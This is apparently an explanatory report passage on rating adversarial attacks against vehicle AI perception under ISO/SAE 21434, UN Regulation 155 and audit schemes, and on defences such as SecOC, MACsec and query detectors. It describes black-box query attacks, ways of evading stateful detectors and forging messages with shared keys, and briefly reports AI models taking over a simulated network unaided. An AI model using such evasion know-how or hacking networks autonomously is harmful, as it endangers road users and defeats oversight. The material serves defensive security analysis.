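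An **extortionist** has little reason to attack the AI. A ransom demand works only if the victim notices the disruption and will pay to end it. The transport engineer Kara Kockelman told 林 that malware could force driverless vehicles to stop running until the problem is fixed. Criminals could do this by disabling the vehicles' software or the servers the vehicles depend on, without misleading a model. Fixing a weakness in a model might take longer than replacing a stolen password, which could give the criminals some extra leverage. However, the company could end the attack by closing the route they used to break in.

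A **saboteur** who only wants to cause damage should also prefer direct commands if they are available. Attacking the AI makes sense when the crash has to look like an accident and the saboteur has time for long preparation. That preparation can be demanding. The RoboTack malware, for example, could be prepared only with the driving software's source code. Raff and colleagues consider attacks on AI a special risk for governments, whose adversaries include states with the resources to try many methods at once. A state could buy cars of the target's type and spend months testing attacks on them. For such a saboteur, a faint pattern found through queries or a surrogate model may be worth the extra effort, because anyone who viewed the recorded images would notice a pasted sign.

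## How should a threat analysis rate this attacker?

A carmaker has to decide which attacks to protect its vehicles against without knowing whether the attacker will be a thief, an extortionist or a saboteur. Vehicle cybersecurity engineers base that decision on a threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA), which rates each attack by how much harm it could do and how hard it is to carry out. In the worked example below, the feasibility rating of a black-box attack on a car's AI drops from "medium" to "very low" if the attacker needs more than a month.

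The procedure comes from ISO/SAE 21434, the cybersecurity standard for the electrical and electronic systems of road vehicles. The standard aims to help engineers keep up with new technology and "evolving attack methods" (ISO/SAE 2021, introduction). It sets out the steps of a TARA but does not prescribe the scoring. Its annexes give example point values and an example risk table, but a company may use others.

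### From a camera image to a risk value

Take a car that brakes automatically for pedestrians and whose front camera sends its images to the driving computer over Automotive Ethernet.

The analyst first lists the assets, meaning anything that could lead to harm if someone reads it, changes it or makes it unavailable. Braking commands and software are obvious entries. The list also needs to include each model's input data and outputs to cover attacks on AI components.

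| Asset | If an attacker can change it | If an attacker can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Camera images on their way to the detector | The detector receives a false or altered scene | The attacker can collect training images for a surrogate |
| Object list, with labels, positions and scores | The planner reacts to false objects or misses real ones | The attacker can see whether an altered image worked |
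| The model's parameters | The attacker can install a model with a hidden trigger | The attacker can prepare white-box attacks |
| Driving recordings that the manufacturer uses for training | The next version of the model may learn something false | The attacker may get the results of passive monitoring |

A threat analysis should count read access to the object list, shown in the right-hand column, as a step towards harm. It lets an attacker see how each change to the image affects the list, and so use the changes as queries instead of making them blindly. An analyst might ignore the list's confidentiality because a stranger does no harm just by knowing a pedestrian's position.

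A damage scenario describes the harm, for example "the car does not brake and hits a pedestrian". The analyst rates its impact on safety, finances, operation and privacy as negligible, moderate, major or severe. Hitting a pedestrian is severe. A wrong speed limit on the dashboard may be negligible if the driver notices it and the car does not act on it. A detector missing a pedestrian in three frames leads to a damage scenario only if the tracker, planner and brakes do not correct the error.

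A threat scenario connects the asset to the damage. For example, someone alters the camera images in transit, so the detector misses the pedestrian and the car does not brake. The analyst then works out which attack paths could cause this. One path might start with a flaw in the head unit, continue to the camera's network, and end with a pattern the attacker prepared on a bench unit. In another, the attacker might replay old images of an empty road instead of using a pattern.

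Each path gets a feasibility rating, and combining it with impact gives a risk value from 1 to 5. In the standard's example table, severe damage gives a risk of 2 if feasibility is very low, 3 if low, 4 if medium and 5 if high. *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (2025) lists a risk of 3 for major damage with medium feasibility and for moderate damage with high feasibility. The company then decides whether to remove the risk, reduce it, share it (through insurance, for example) or accept it. A TARA does not separately score how hard an attack is to detect, though Dede and colleagues did rate this in their man-in-the-middle scenario.

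### Easy steps can make a harder path

An attack on a vehicle's AI takes several steps, and rating them one at a time can be misleading. *Security Engineering for ISO 21434* (2020) works through a three-step attack path. The first step takes an expert 14 days, the second takes an expert 7 days, and the third takes a proficient person one day. The last two steps need restricted information, and none needs special equipment or a particular opportunity. Each step is highly feasible, and so is the whole path. The paper rates the expertise needed for the path at the level of its most demanding step.

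In the standard's example point scheme, a higher total means a harder attack. The three steps score 10, 10 and 6. The whole path requires 22 days, an expert and restricted information, for a total of 13 points, the highest score that still counts as "high" feasibility. If the one-day step also required specialised equipment, that step would score 10 and still rate "high", but the path would score 17 and its rating would drop to "medium".

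This matters when different teams analyse different parts of the car. One team may rate the break-in through the head unit and another the attack on the detector. Neither rating alone gives the feasibility of making the car hit a pedestrian, because the attacker has to complete both steps.

### 29, 18 and 31 points

*Automotive Hardware Attacks* (2026) and *Risk Assessment Graphs* (2023) reproduce the standard's example scale, which has five factors.

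| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a day 0, a week 1, a month 4, six months 17, longer 19 |
| Specialist expertise | Layperson 0, proficient 3, expert 6, several experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the item | Public 0, restricted 3, confidential 7, strictly confidential 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several bespoke items 9 |

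A total of 0 to 13 means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low.

The next table applies the scale to four versions of the attack on the pedestrian detector. The factor levels are illustrative, and an analyst would have to justify each one for a particular car.

| Attack | Time | Expertise | Knowledge | Window | Equipment | Total | Feasibility | Risk if damage is severe |
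|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box, using the secret design | 4 | 6 | 11 | 4 | 4 | 29 | Very low | 2 |
| Black-box, ready within a month | 4 | 6 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 18 | Medium | 4 |
| Black-box, ready within six months | 17 | 6 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 31 | Very low | 2 |
| Black-box, within a month, with difficult access | 4 | 6 | 0 | 10 | 4 | 24 | Low | 3 |

An attack that needs only public knowledge scores 11 points lower than one that needs the secret design. If everything else stays the same, its feasibility rating rises from "very low" to "medium". But working without the design may take longer, and going from one month to six adds 13 points, so the attack would then rate as slightly harder than the white-box version. Needing less knowledge raises feasibility only if it removes more points than any extra time, access, expertise and equipment add.

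The score is also very sensitive to one boundary in the time ratings. In the black-box rows with moderate access, the factors other than time add up to 14, so the total is 18 for a job that takes four weeks and 31 for one that takes five. No time estimate puts the attack in the "low" category, because the total skips that range. An analyst who is unsure whether the work takes three weeks or three months should report both results.

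*Automotive Hardware Attacks* explains that elapsed time covers finding a vulnerability, developing an exploit and applying it, so weeks spent on a bench unit count even though nobody has touched the victim's car. The queries are probably a small part of this time, since even the slowest attack in the earlier table of query counts takes 25 hours per image. Getting the bench unit to run, learning the camera's data format and finding a change that works in many scenes could take much longer, but none of the experiments described so far timed all of these steps on a production driving computer.

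The window of opportunity score should reflect the hardest access the attack path requires. The attacker has unlimited access to a bench unit they own, but may be able to reach the victim's camera link only while the car is running and connected. Because the path needs both, an analyst who scores only the bench work would enter 0 points when the correct score is 4 or 10.

### Attacking the second car

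All these totals describe the first successful attack. Suppose the attacker spends six months developing software that a less skilled accomplice can use. To attack another car of the same type, the accomplice might need a week (1 point), proficient skills (3), no secret knowledge (0), moderate access (4) and standard equipment (0). The total is 8, which is "high" feasibility, even though the first attack scored 31.

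Gupta and Passerone make the same point without scores. They write that attacks on models are harder at first, but that an attacker can reuse an extracted model across many vehicles. The flaws used to break in can be reusable too. In *heise's report on BSI*, the German Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) describes how security researchers combined twelve flaws in a Czech manufacturer's infotainment systems to install malware over Bluetooth. Finding such a chain takes skill, but repeating the attack mostly requires getting within Bluetooth range of another affected car. An estimated 1.4 million vehicles had the flaws.

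The impact rating does not make up for this, because the usual safety scale ends at life-threatening or fatal injuries. An attack that could kill one person and an attack that could kill hundreds are both rated "severe". A TARA that stores only one number per attack path therefore does not distinguish an attack that works only in a laboratory from one that can be used against a fleet, but separate ratings for development and reuse would. The reuse rating should assume that the target runs the software version the attack was developed on and that the pattern works in new scenes, since otherwise the attack needs further development.

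### Should a secret model earn points?

The survey *Security of the Image Processing Pipeline for Camera-based Sensing in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) applies the standard's scheme to attacks on camera systems. It gives white-box knowledge 11 points, the maximum for knowledge. There is a reasonable case for this rating, because in the steering experiments by Deng and colleagues, attackers without access to the target's parameters or outputs did far worse than those with full knowledge.

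The points apply to a single attack path, not to the whole car. Someone who pastes a stop sign into the camera stream doesn't need the model's parameters, so protecting them doesn't make this attack harder. If the analyst enters 11 points for every path because the model file is encrypted, the total for this attack rises from 18 to 29, and it looks as difficult as the white-box one. The attacker does need to know the camera's data format. If that information is restricted, the total is 21 and the feasibility is "low". If it is confidential, the total is 25 and the feasibility is "very low". The analyst should then check whether an attacker could work out the format from a car they had bought, since the attack would then require time instead of secret knowledge.

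A rating can also count the same obstacle twice. An attacker who receives the design from an insider needs strictly confidential knowledge but may need little time, while one who extracts the model from a bench unit needs time and equipment but can start from public knowledge. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* rates debug probes as standard equipment, and oscilloscopes and glitchers, which briefly disturb a chip's power supply, as specialised. Specialised equipment, the kind used in the Berlin attack on Tesla's Autopilot computer, adds only 4 points. Adding 11 points for strictly confidential knowledge to the points for several months of extraction work would count the design's secrecy twice, because the extraction is how the attacker overcomes it.

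Secrecy can also disappear all at once if someone publishes the extracted parameters. The knowledge rating then drops to 0 points for every attacker, and the attack may take less time. A manufacturer can replace a leaked password in minutes, but replacing the model takes longer because the new one needs training and testing. Analysts should therefore award points for secrecy only on attack paths that require the secret, and should not treat a severe risk as acceptable because of those points alone.

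### When AI does some of the hacking

The time and expertise scores are based on assumptions about the attacker, and AI is changing what attackers can do. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that AI models had taken over a simulated company network without human help, in a test that favoured the attacker.

Because the target was not a vehicle, the result is evidence about the steps of an attack on a car's AI that resemble ordinary hacking, such as finding flaws in a head unit or a manufacturer's servers. It is much weaker evidence about the other steps, which may include obtaining a driving computer, getting it to run on a bench and altering camera data within strict time limits.

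Even so, it is a good reason for an analyst to test how much the rating depends on human speed and skill. Suppose AI help cuts the black-box attack from six months to one and lets a proficient person do an expert's work. Time falls from 17 points to 4 and expertise from 6 to 3, so the total falls from 31 to 15. Feasibility rises from "very low" to "medium" and the risk from 2 to 4, although the window of opportunity and the equipment have not changed.

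A shift of 16 points is plausible. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* reports that differences in expert knowledge moved the ratings for time and expertise by up to 16 points in its own examples, while the "medium" category is only 6 points wide and "low" is 5. It also notes that analysts rate both factors against what experts know at the time. A car may stay on the road for fifteen years after that. Scores from 2023 that assume skilled attackers are scarce probably make some attacks look harder than they now are, and analysts should redo them before relying on them.

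### Gupta and Passerone's threat model

Gupta and Passerone start instead from biometric systems such as fingerprint scanners, for which researchers have catalogued sixteen points of attack, and map these onto a vehicle's vision system. The result is a list of five kinds of asset (inputs, data, models, outputs and interfaces) and eight types of attack. They do not score the attacks under ISO/SAE 21434, but their list would be a useful starting point for the asset step of a TARA.

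Gupta and Passerone also separate three kinds of access. Physical access lets an attacker place objects near the car or interfere with its sensors, remote access lets them manipulate signals and messages, and privileged access lets them change software, stored data or models. Gupta and Passerone do not assume that one attacker has all three, and they judge each attack by the access it needs. A TARA should do the same. If an attack path depends on write access to the camera link and read access to the object list, its rating should include the effort of getting both.

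Their treatment of outputs fits an intruder on the internal network less well. They list object labels, positions and confidence scores as assets, but regard outputs and interfaces as secondary. In their scheme, false outputs result from altered inputs or a corrupted model, and man-in-the-middle attacks take place between the sensors and the software that processes their data. An intruder who rewrites the object list between detector and planner changes neither the detector's input nor the model. A threat analysis that covers this attacker needs separate entries for outputs and the links that carry them.

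Gupta and Passerone conclude that inputs are the most exposed part of the system, mainly because anyone can use a printed patch or a light source without touching the car. They also rate many man-in-the-middle attacks as needing only low to medium capability, for example if a communication interface is exposed. That rating may be fair for an open interface, but the attacker in the worked example first has to get into the onboard system, and even the easiest first attack scores 18. Gupta and Passerone also suggest that model extraction may be easy to scale because it relies on repeated remote queries, but a car does not normally answer remote queries to its detector.

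### What UN Regulation 155 requires

UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) makes a risk assessment a condition for approving a new type of vehicle in countries that apply it, including those of the EU. UNECE is the UN body that hosts international vehicle rules. The consolidated text of January 2025 requires the manufacturer to carry out an "exhaustive" assessment of the vehicle's critical elements, how they interact, and how they connect to external systems. The authority must refuse approval if the manufacturer has not considered all the threats listed in an annex. The regulation does not prescribe a scoring scale and mentions ISO/SAE 21434 only as an example of the knowledge that assessors should have.

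Several threats in the annex match steps in an attack on a vehicle's AI.

| Threat in the annex | Possible step in an attack on the AI |
|---|---|
| Man-in-the-middle attack (6.2) | Altering images between camera and detector |
| Interception of information (7.1) | Reading the object list to see how the detector responds |
| Malicious internal messages (11.1) | Sending false objects to the planner |
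| Extraction of proprietary software (19.1) | Copying the model |
| Circumventing network separation (29.2) | Moving from the head unit to the camera's network |

A manufacturer could address every row of the annex and still overlook the AI. The annex describes software extraction as "product piracy", which suggests a commercial loss rather than preparation for a crash. It lists malicious messages, but not well-formed images that make an intact model give the wrong answer. BSI (2023) said in a presentation that important automotive regulations largely lacked AI-specific features. However, the manufacturer must also consider "any other relevant risk", so the absence of adversarial examples from the annex is not a good reason to leave them out of the analysis.

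The score also affects which security measures the authority tests. The authority tests a sample and concentrates on risks that the assessment rates as high, although it may test others. A black-box attack with a total of 31 is therefore less likely to be tested than one with a total of 18. If the manufacturer has underestimated the attacker, the authority may miss the mistake because it starts from the same rating.

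Manufacturers must also keep the assessment current, monitor vehicles on the road, and report to the authority at least once a year on new attacks and on whether their protections still work. These duties give manufacturers a legal reason to rescore old attack paths when AI tools improve or someone publishes a vehicle's AI model. Vehicles must provide data for analysing attempted and successful attacks. The regulation does not explicitly require these data to include the images a detector received, which investigators might need to recognise a pasted sign or a faint pattern.

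### Rules for automated driving and for AI

On 24 June 2026, UNECE's vehicle forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers must run a safety management system and present a safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk, with evidence from simulation, test tracks and real roads. The system must drive at least as safely as a competent human, and monitoring continues after the vehicles go into service. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle rules, lists this as regulation 185 and says it covers cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises a companion text that sets out similar requirements as a global technical regulation.

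These rules are mainly about safe driving, while Regulation 155 deals with attackers, but the two overlap. Tests of the whole driving system can show whether a false detection leads to a collision, which a TARA needs for its impact rating. The new regulation also requires a data recorder, which could help investigators if it stores the right data. However, according to GlobalAutoRegs, the working group lists remote assistance and connectivity among the topics that the first versions do not address. Both can open a route into the onboard system.

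In December 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, a voluntary specification on safety and artificial intelligence in road vehicles. It deals with unsafe behaviour caused by an AI component's shortcomings or by faults. A safety engineer might use it to argue that a detector rarely misses pedestrians in ordinary traffic. That argument does not cover an attacker who chooses when the detector fails and which pedestrian it misses, so the specification complements a TARA but cannot replace one.

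The EU's AI Act does not directly require carmakers to protect vehicle AI against adversarial examples and poisoned training data, although Article 15 covers such protection for high-risk systems. DEKRA (2025), a vehicle inspection company, notes that the EU classifies driver assistance as high-risk because a malfunction could endanger people. However, Article 2 exempts AI in products under the EU's vehicle type-approval laws from most of the Act, including the duties for high-risk systems. The European Commission must take those requirements into account when it writes new AI rules under the type-approval laws, so carmakers could face such a duty later.

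UNECE's forum also adopted a set of considerations on AI in vehicles in June 2024. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, manufacturers should validate AI systems before deployment, and an AI update should not significantly change a certified function without renewed certification. This could slow a manufacturer that wants to retrain its detector every few months so that prepared attacks stop working.

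### Fifty audit requirements and one failed test

None of these rules specifies how an auditor should test a traffic-sign classifier against an attacker. BSI, the car-parts supplier ZF and the testing company TÜVIT tried to fill that gap in a project called AIMobilityAuditPrep. *Towards Audit Requirements for AI-Based Systems in Mobility Applications* (Alagarswamy, Berghoff et al., 2023) describes the project's 50 proposed requirements and applies three of them to a classifier trained on German traffic signs.

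The requirements cover performance, robustness, explainability, monitoring and documentation. Auditors choose among them according to the system's automotive safety integrity level, which runs from A for the lowest risk to D for the highest. That level depends on how badly people could get hurt, how often the dangerous situation arises and whether someone can still control it, but not on how hard an attack is. A robustness test can therefore remain mandatory in an audit even if the TARA rates the attack's feasibility as very low.

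For each test, the auditor chooses and justifies the parameters, describes the procedure and gives a pass or fail verdict. One requirement limits the error in the worst case. Alagarswamy and colleagues required at least 90% accuracy and chose heavy rain as the worst case. On 2,580 images with simulated rain, the classifier was about 79% accurate, so it failed. When they replaced the rain with PGD, the repeated gradient attack, accuracy fell to about 21%.

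The same classifier passed the other two tests. Its developers had kept the training and test images separate, and heat maps showed that it based its decisions mainly on the centre of the sign. Sound data handling and a plausible explanation of its decisions evidently do not protect a model against deliberate changes to its input.

An analyst cannot copy the 21% into the worked example, though. PGD uses the model's gradient, so the test represents a white-box attacker. Its perturbation budget of 0.3 is also large if pixel values run from 0 to 1, as they usually do. To support a black-box rating, an auditor would have to limit the number of queries or prepare the attack on a surrogate model. The 90% limit was also only an example, and Alagarswamy and colleagues leave it to experts in the field to choose one for a real product.

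They consider physical attacks a larger threat than digital ones such as PGD, and more important to test. This is sensible for attackers outside the car, but the digital test is the realistic one for an intruder who can write to the camera link. They also seem to assume an outside attacker when they compare ten driving functions and rate attacks on the prediction of other road users' behaviour as "unrealistic". One of their criteria is whether an attacker has a direct interface to the AI component, and write access to the object list could provide one.

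Fernández Llorca and colleagues propose broader audit criteria, under which auditors would check the model's design and test its robustness and defences as part of the whole system. Testing the whole system fits the evidence that trackers and planners stop some attacks and let others through. But the proposal would leave audits against model theft to the owner's discretion, without a third party. This treats the theft as the owner's loss, although other road users also have an interest in the audit if a stolen model makes it easier to cause a crash.

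### What the follow-up project produced

BSI followed the first project with AIMobilityAudit, again with ZF and TÜVIT. B2B Cyber Security, a trade news site, reported that the new project would run until September 2024 and develop concrete test criteria and recommendations for vehicle safety tests. BSI's *Automated driving as an AI application area* had described the 50 requirements as a first step towards a technical guideline.

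The project's main result appears to be a method for developing tests. *Digital attack surfaces in the car*, by the consultancy ADVISORI, describes a process for deriving and evaluating test criteria for AI systems. This matches BSI's *Process Guidelines for Derivation and Practical Evaluation of AI Security Requirements* (2025), which is very probably the project's output. BSI submitted the guidelines to UNECE's working party on automated vehicles in January 2025. Such a process can help a manufacturer justify which attacker it tests against and where it sets the limit for failure, but it does not by itself give regulators a common pass mark for every detector.

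GlobalAutoRegs' *Working Party on Automated and Connected Vehicles* lists the guideline under an agenda item for exchanging views on AI in vehicles, and that submission has not made it a binding UN requirement. BSI has also started work on A5, a general framework for auditing AI. According to usd's *A5* (2026), BSI accepted comments on the draft until 31 August 2026. The draft is for providers and operators of AI systems in all sectors, so carmakers would still need to add the attack paths, driving tests and failure limits that apply to a vehicle.

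## Which defences hold against an attacker inside the vehicle?

Authentication on the camera link is the strongest defence against someone who alters images in transit. It stops working once the attacker controls the camera or the driving computer, because both hold valid keys. Most other defences either make an attack slower to prepare or limit the damage from a wrong output.

### A check value on every message

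Secure Onboard Communication (SecOC) adds a short check value to each message between ECUs. AUTOSAR, a partnership of carmakers and suppliers that standardises vehicle software, defines the rules in its *Specification of Secure Onboard Communication Protocol* (2024).

The sender and receiver share a secret key. The sender puts the key, the message's identifier, its content and a counter through a cryptographic function, attaches the resulting check value to the message, and then raises the counter by one. The receiver repeats the calculation and drops the message if the check values differ. An intruder who changes a speed from 50 to 80 cannot compute the matching check value without the key.

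The counter stops replay. Without it, an attacker could record a genuine message and resend it later with a check value that is still correct. Suppose the receiver last accepted a message with counter 1,000. To save space, each message carries only the last eight bits of its counter, which are 232 for 1,000. When the attacker resends that message, the receiver takes the full counter to be the next number above 1,000 with the same last eight bits, which is 1,256. The recorded check value was computed with 1,000, so it does not match.

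Protection against replayed messages fails if the receiver loses its message counter in a restart. *Replay-Protected Authenticated Encryption for CAN FD with Ascon-AEAD128 and Flash-Persisted Freshness* (2026) describes a remedy for CAN FD, a version of CAN with longer messages. About every 1,024 messages, the sender and receiver each save a number higher than any counter value they will use before the next save. After a restart, each resumes counting from above its saved number.

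The main drawback of SecOC on older networks is the space it takes up in each message. One standard profile uses 24 bits for the check value and 8 for the counter, which is half the data a classic CAN message can carry. A random guess at a 24-bit value succeeds once in about 16.8 million attempts. An attacker sending 100 forged messages a second would need 47 hours on average, or less if the receiver tries several counter values for each message. AUTOSAR notes that the US standards institute NIST considers a check value of 64 bits or more sufficient against guessing.

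Short counters can also cause a receiver to reject genuine messages. The profile for CAN sends only four counter bits, so after 16 lost messages in a row, the receiver's first reconstruction of the counter is wrong. *Extending AUTOSAR's Counter-based Solution for Freshness of Authenticated Messages in Vehicles* proposes a profile that recovers faster.

A threat analysis should check how the manufacturer has configured SecOC. One profile has no counter, and an optional setting accepts messages that fail verification. Even a correct counter does not reveal a steady delay. If an attacker holds back every message by one second, the counters stay in order, but a vehicle travelling at 50 km/h has moved 14 metres by the time the data arrive. Detecting the delay requires time stamps or a time limit.

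### One key for many computers

MACsec protects links in Automotive Ethernet, and CANsec is a planned equivalent for CAN XL. Both use check values and counters, and can encrypt the data. However, *Robust Multicast Origin Authentication in MACsec and CANsec for Automotive Scenarios* (Cena, Seno and Scanzio, 2025) points out that when one sender has several receivers, they all hold the same key, so any of them can pose as the sender.

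One example is wheel speed, which the anti-lock brakes need and a music system may use to adjust the volume. If the two share a key, an attacker who takes over the music system could send the brakes false wheel speeds with a valid check value. The same could happen with camera images if the driving computer shared a key with a parking display.

If several ECUs share a key, an attacker who controls one of them can forge messages from the others. A separate key for each receiver would prevent this but use more bandwidth. Digital signatures would also prevent it, because only the sender holds the secret key, but they take too much computation for the small processors in many ECUs. Switches with firewalls can block many attacks from inside the vehicle, though they cost more than a shared bus and add delay.

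Cena and colleagues propose a cheaper method based on a chain of keys. The sender picks a random final key Kₙ and applies a one-way function H repeatedly, so that

Kᵢ₋₁ = H(Kᵢ).

The receivers start with K₀. Each message reveals the next key in the chain, and a receiver checks that key by applying H to it, which should give the previous key. A compromised music system cannot run H backwards to find a key that the sender has not yet revealed.

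A man-in-the-middle attacker can hold back a message, copy its new key into a false message, and forward the false message instead. Cena and colleagues exclude this attacker because nobody can hold back a message on a shared bus. But an attacker who controls a switch can hold back messages from a camera connected through it.

### Protecting images from sensor to chip

MACsec protects each network link separately, so a compromised switch between two links can still alter the data. MIPI Alliance's *Introducing the MIPI Security Framework* describes protection that runs from the camera's sensor to the chip that processes the images. The alliance is an industry group whose CSI-2 standard is widely used for vehicle cameras. The sensor computes a check value and the chip verifies it, so a switch or bridge between them cannot alter the picture unnoticed.

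The camera extensions that include this protection date from April 2024, according to MIPI Alliance's *MIPI CSE*. MIPI Alliance's *What's New in MIPI Security* describes another specification for the channel that carries commands to the camera. That channel matters because Peri and Wool's tool paused the camera with a command, and their defence of varying the frame width fails if the attacker can read the width requests.

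Manufacturers can choose how much to protect, since the extra computation uses power and produces heat. Two of the choices matter for attacks on AI:

- **Encryption is optional.** The lighter version, meant for sensors that send less than about 2 gigabits a second, has none. Uncompressed colour video of 1920 by 1080 pixels at 30 frames a second takes about 1.5 gigabits, so it could fall in this group. An intruder who taps the link could then still collect images to train a surrogate.
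- **Protection can cover only part of a frame.** In the tests by Peri and Wool, a stripe of 135 rows out of 1,216 was enough for a false stop sign. Leaving a similar stripe unprotected could leave room for the same attack.

Camera authentication also makes it harder for an attacker to work on a bench unit, because the driving computer should reject images from a device that imitates the camera. The attacker could place a screen in front of the genuine camera, but would lose exact control over the pixels.

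MIPI Alliance is describing its own design and does not report how it performed against attackers. Even a perfect implementation would prove only where an image came from. A genuine camera also signs images of stickers or projected signs, and malware in the driving computer can alter an image after the chip has verified it.

### Keeping outputs away from the attacker

SecOC authenticates messages but does not encrypt them. *CINNAMON* (2021) concludes that SecOC can stop every attack the paper considers except information gathering. *Deep Defence on Wheels* (2026) notes that an intruder on a CAN bus can record all its traffic. If a detector's object list travels over such a bus with only SecOC to protect it, the attacker can still monitor the list passively or use it to read the result of a query.

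Encryption stops anyone without the key from reading the messages. Inside the driving computer, narrow permissions similarly limit what each program can read. A logging program that needs only time stamps should receive only time stamps, but AVGuardian found modules in Apollo with more permissions than they needed. Developers have to spend time splitting messages into smaller parts and updating the permissions whenever a module changes. The permissions also fail if the attacker gains control of the operating system that enforces them.

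Manufacturers can also remove confidence scores from any data that leaves the driving computer. This slows query attacks but doesn't stop them, because an attacker who sees only labels can still search for the point where the label changes. In experiments by Ilyas and colleagues, the attacker needed more than 200 times as many queries without scores as with them.

Rounding the scores is an even weaker defence, because the attacker can use a larger probe. Suppose the toy detector, whose score is 0.5 + 2a − 3b, reports scores to one decimal place. Raising or lowering a by 0.01 returns 0.5 both times, but changing it by 0.1 in each direction returns 0.7 and 0.3, which gives the correct slope of 2.

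Removing confidence scores everywhere could make the car drive worse, since trackers and fusion software may use them to weight each detection. A manufacturer could keep the scores on the channels that need them and leave them out of logs, displays and diagnostic data.

### Looking for near-copies

Most query attacks submit the same image thousands of times with small changes. A defender can store a compact code for each recent input and raise an alarm when too many new inputs resemble an old one. Li, Shan and colleagues (2022) tested such a system in *Blacklight*. The system detected all eight attacks they tried, often after a few queries, and blocked them by rejecting the suspicious inputs.

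In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure Against Black-box Attacks*, Feng, Hooda and colleagues (2023) then adapted existing attacks to evade these defences. The adapted attacks first used some queries to learn how similar two inputs could be before the defence reacted, then kept later queries just different enough to pass. This raised the attacks' success rate against recent stateful defences from almost 0% to almost 100% on several datasets.

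Both works concern models that answer separate requests, as online services do, where two customers rarely submit nearly identical photographs. But a car's camera routinely records near-copies. During a one-minute wait at a red light, a camera running at 30 frames a second records 1,800 frames of almost the same scene, with small differences caused by camera noise and changing light. An alarm set to ignore those differences can also miss small probes.

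A better detector might check whether the differences between queries look natural. The NES attack, for example, adds a random pattern to one query and subtracts it from the next. Camera noise would not produce such a pair. An attacker who knew about this check could send the two queries far apart or use another method.

It is also unclear what a car should do after an alarm. An online service can close the customer's account, but a car cannot safely reject its own camera images for long. On a bench unit, the attacker can ignore the alarm and restart the computer to clear its memory, unless the manufacturer stores the record permanently. Attacks prepared on a surrogate, and false scenes such as a pasted stop sign, do not need repeated queries to the target.

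### Training on altered images

Adversarial training includes attacks in the model's own training. Yan and Yin write the aim as

min over θ of E[ max L(f_θ(x′), y) ], with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε.

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, L measures its error and E is the average over the training data. For each image x, the inner step searches within the budget ε for the altered version x′ that causes the largest error. The outer step then adjusts the parameters to reduce that error. With a ten-step search, each round of training needs about eleven times the usual gradient computation.

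Yan and Yin consider the method effective even when a model leaks or the attacker relies on transfer, but it still leaves many errors. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) reached 74% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten categories, against attacks that could change each pixel value by about 3% of its range. Finding small objects in a street scene is a different and harder task, so the figure does not give a failure rate for a car.

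The size of the changes is the larger problem. A model trained against changes of 3% has no particular protection against changes of 20%, which an intruder on a data link can make. The training also does not help against a pasted stop sign, because the model is supposed to recognise stop signs.

Another method, randomised smoothing, gives a mathematical guarantee. The software adds random noise to many copies of an image, runs the model on each copy, and returns the most common answer. If the top answer has a probability of at least p_A and every other answer at most p_B, no change smaller than

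R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can alter the result. The strength of the noise is σ, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. R limits the total change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values.

With σ = 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, R is about 0.32. Spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 colour image, this allows each value to change by only about 0.0008, a fifth of one brightness step in an ordinary image file. The guarantee holds, but only for changes far smaller than an intruder on the camera link can make. The defence also takes a lot of computation, since 1,000 noisy copies per frame at 30 frames a second means 30,000 runs of the model every second.

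### Checking the result against other evidence

A defence can expose a false scene most easily by using evidence that the attacker does not control. For example, Hallyburton and colleagues used the camera to compare 3D positions, which stopped most attacks on LiDAR data. The AD² detector compares overlapping camera views.

These checks depend on separate data paths as much as on separate sensors. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of taking over each of two sensor links. If the links are independent, the chance of controlling both is 1%. If both links pass through the same switch, and the attacker has a 10% chance of taking over that switch, the chance of controlling both is 10%. Adding a second camera to the switch would not change that chance.

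The software can also compare what the camera detects with a map. If the camera detects a stop sign on a motorway where the map has none, the software can treat the sign as doubtful. If the camera misses a sign that is on the map, the car can stop anyway. But roadworks and new signs make maps wrong, and maps don't show pedestrians. An attacker may also be able to alter the map through its update channel or make the car misjudge its own position. The designer still has to decide what the car does when the sources disagree. If it brakes whenever any source signals danger, an attacker can still easily cause false stops.

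### A simple controller that can take over

A fallback controller limits the damage when the main system has already made a wrong decision. It runs on a separate computer, follows a few fixed rules and can override the main system's commands. One such rule brakes if the distance to the object ahead falls below

d = v·t + v²/(2a),

where v is the car's speed relative to a stationary object, t is the reaction time and a is the braking strength. At 50 km/h, with a reaction time of half a second and braking at 6 metres per second squared, d is about 23 metres. With its own radar, this controller could brake for a stopped car that an attacker had removed from the camera images.

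The rule contains no learned model, so an attacker cannot search for a pattern that confuses it, but false radar data would still cause errors. The rule also needs its own connection to the brakes, because an attacker who controls the main computer could otherwise block its commands. The controller in this example would not help if an attacker hid a red light, since radar cannot detect the light's colour.

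Cautious defences can also stop the car unnecessarily, as Interfuser's safety controller did even without an attack. If the fallback always stops the car, an extortionist or cargo thief only has to trigger it. A safer design might have the car continue slowly to a suitable place before stopping, but this requires perception that the attacker may already have corrupted.

### Intrusion detectors can be fooled too

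Many proposed defences use a learned model to monitor the CAN bus and raise an alarm when messages look unusual. This intrusion detector is itself an AI component that an attacker can try to attack.

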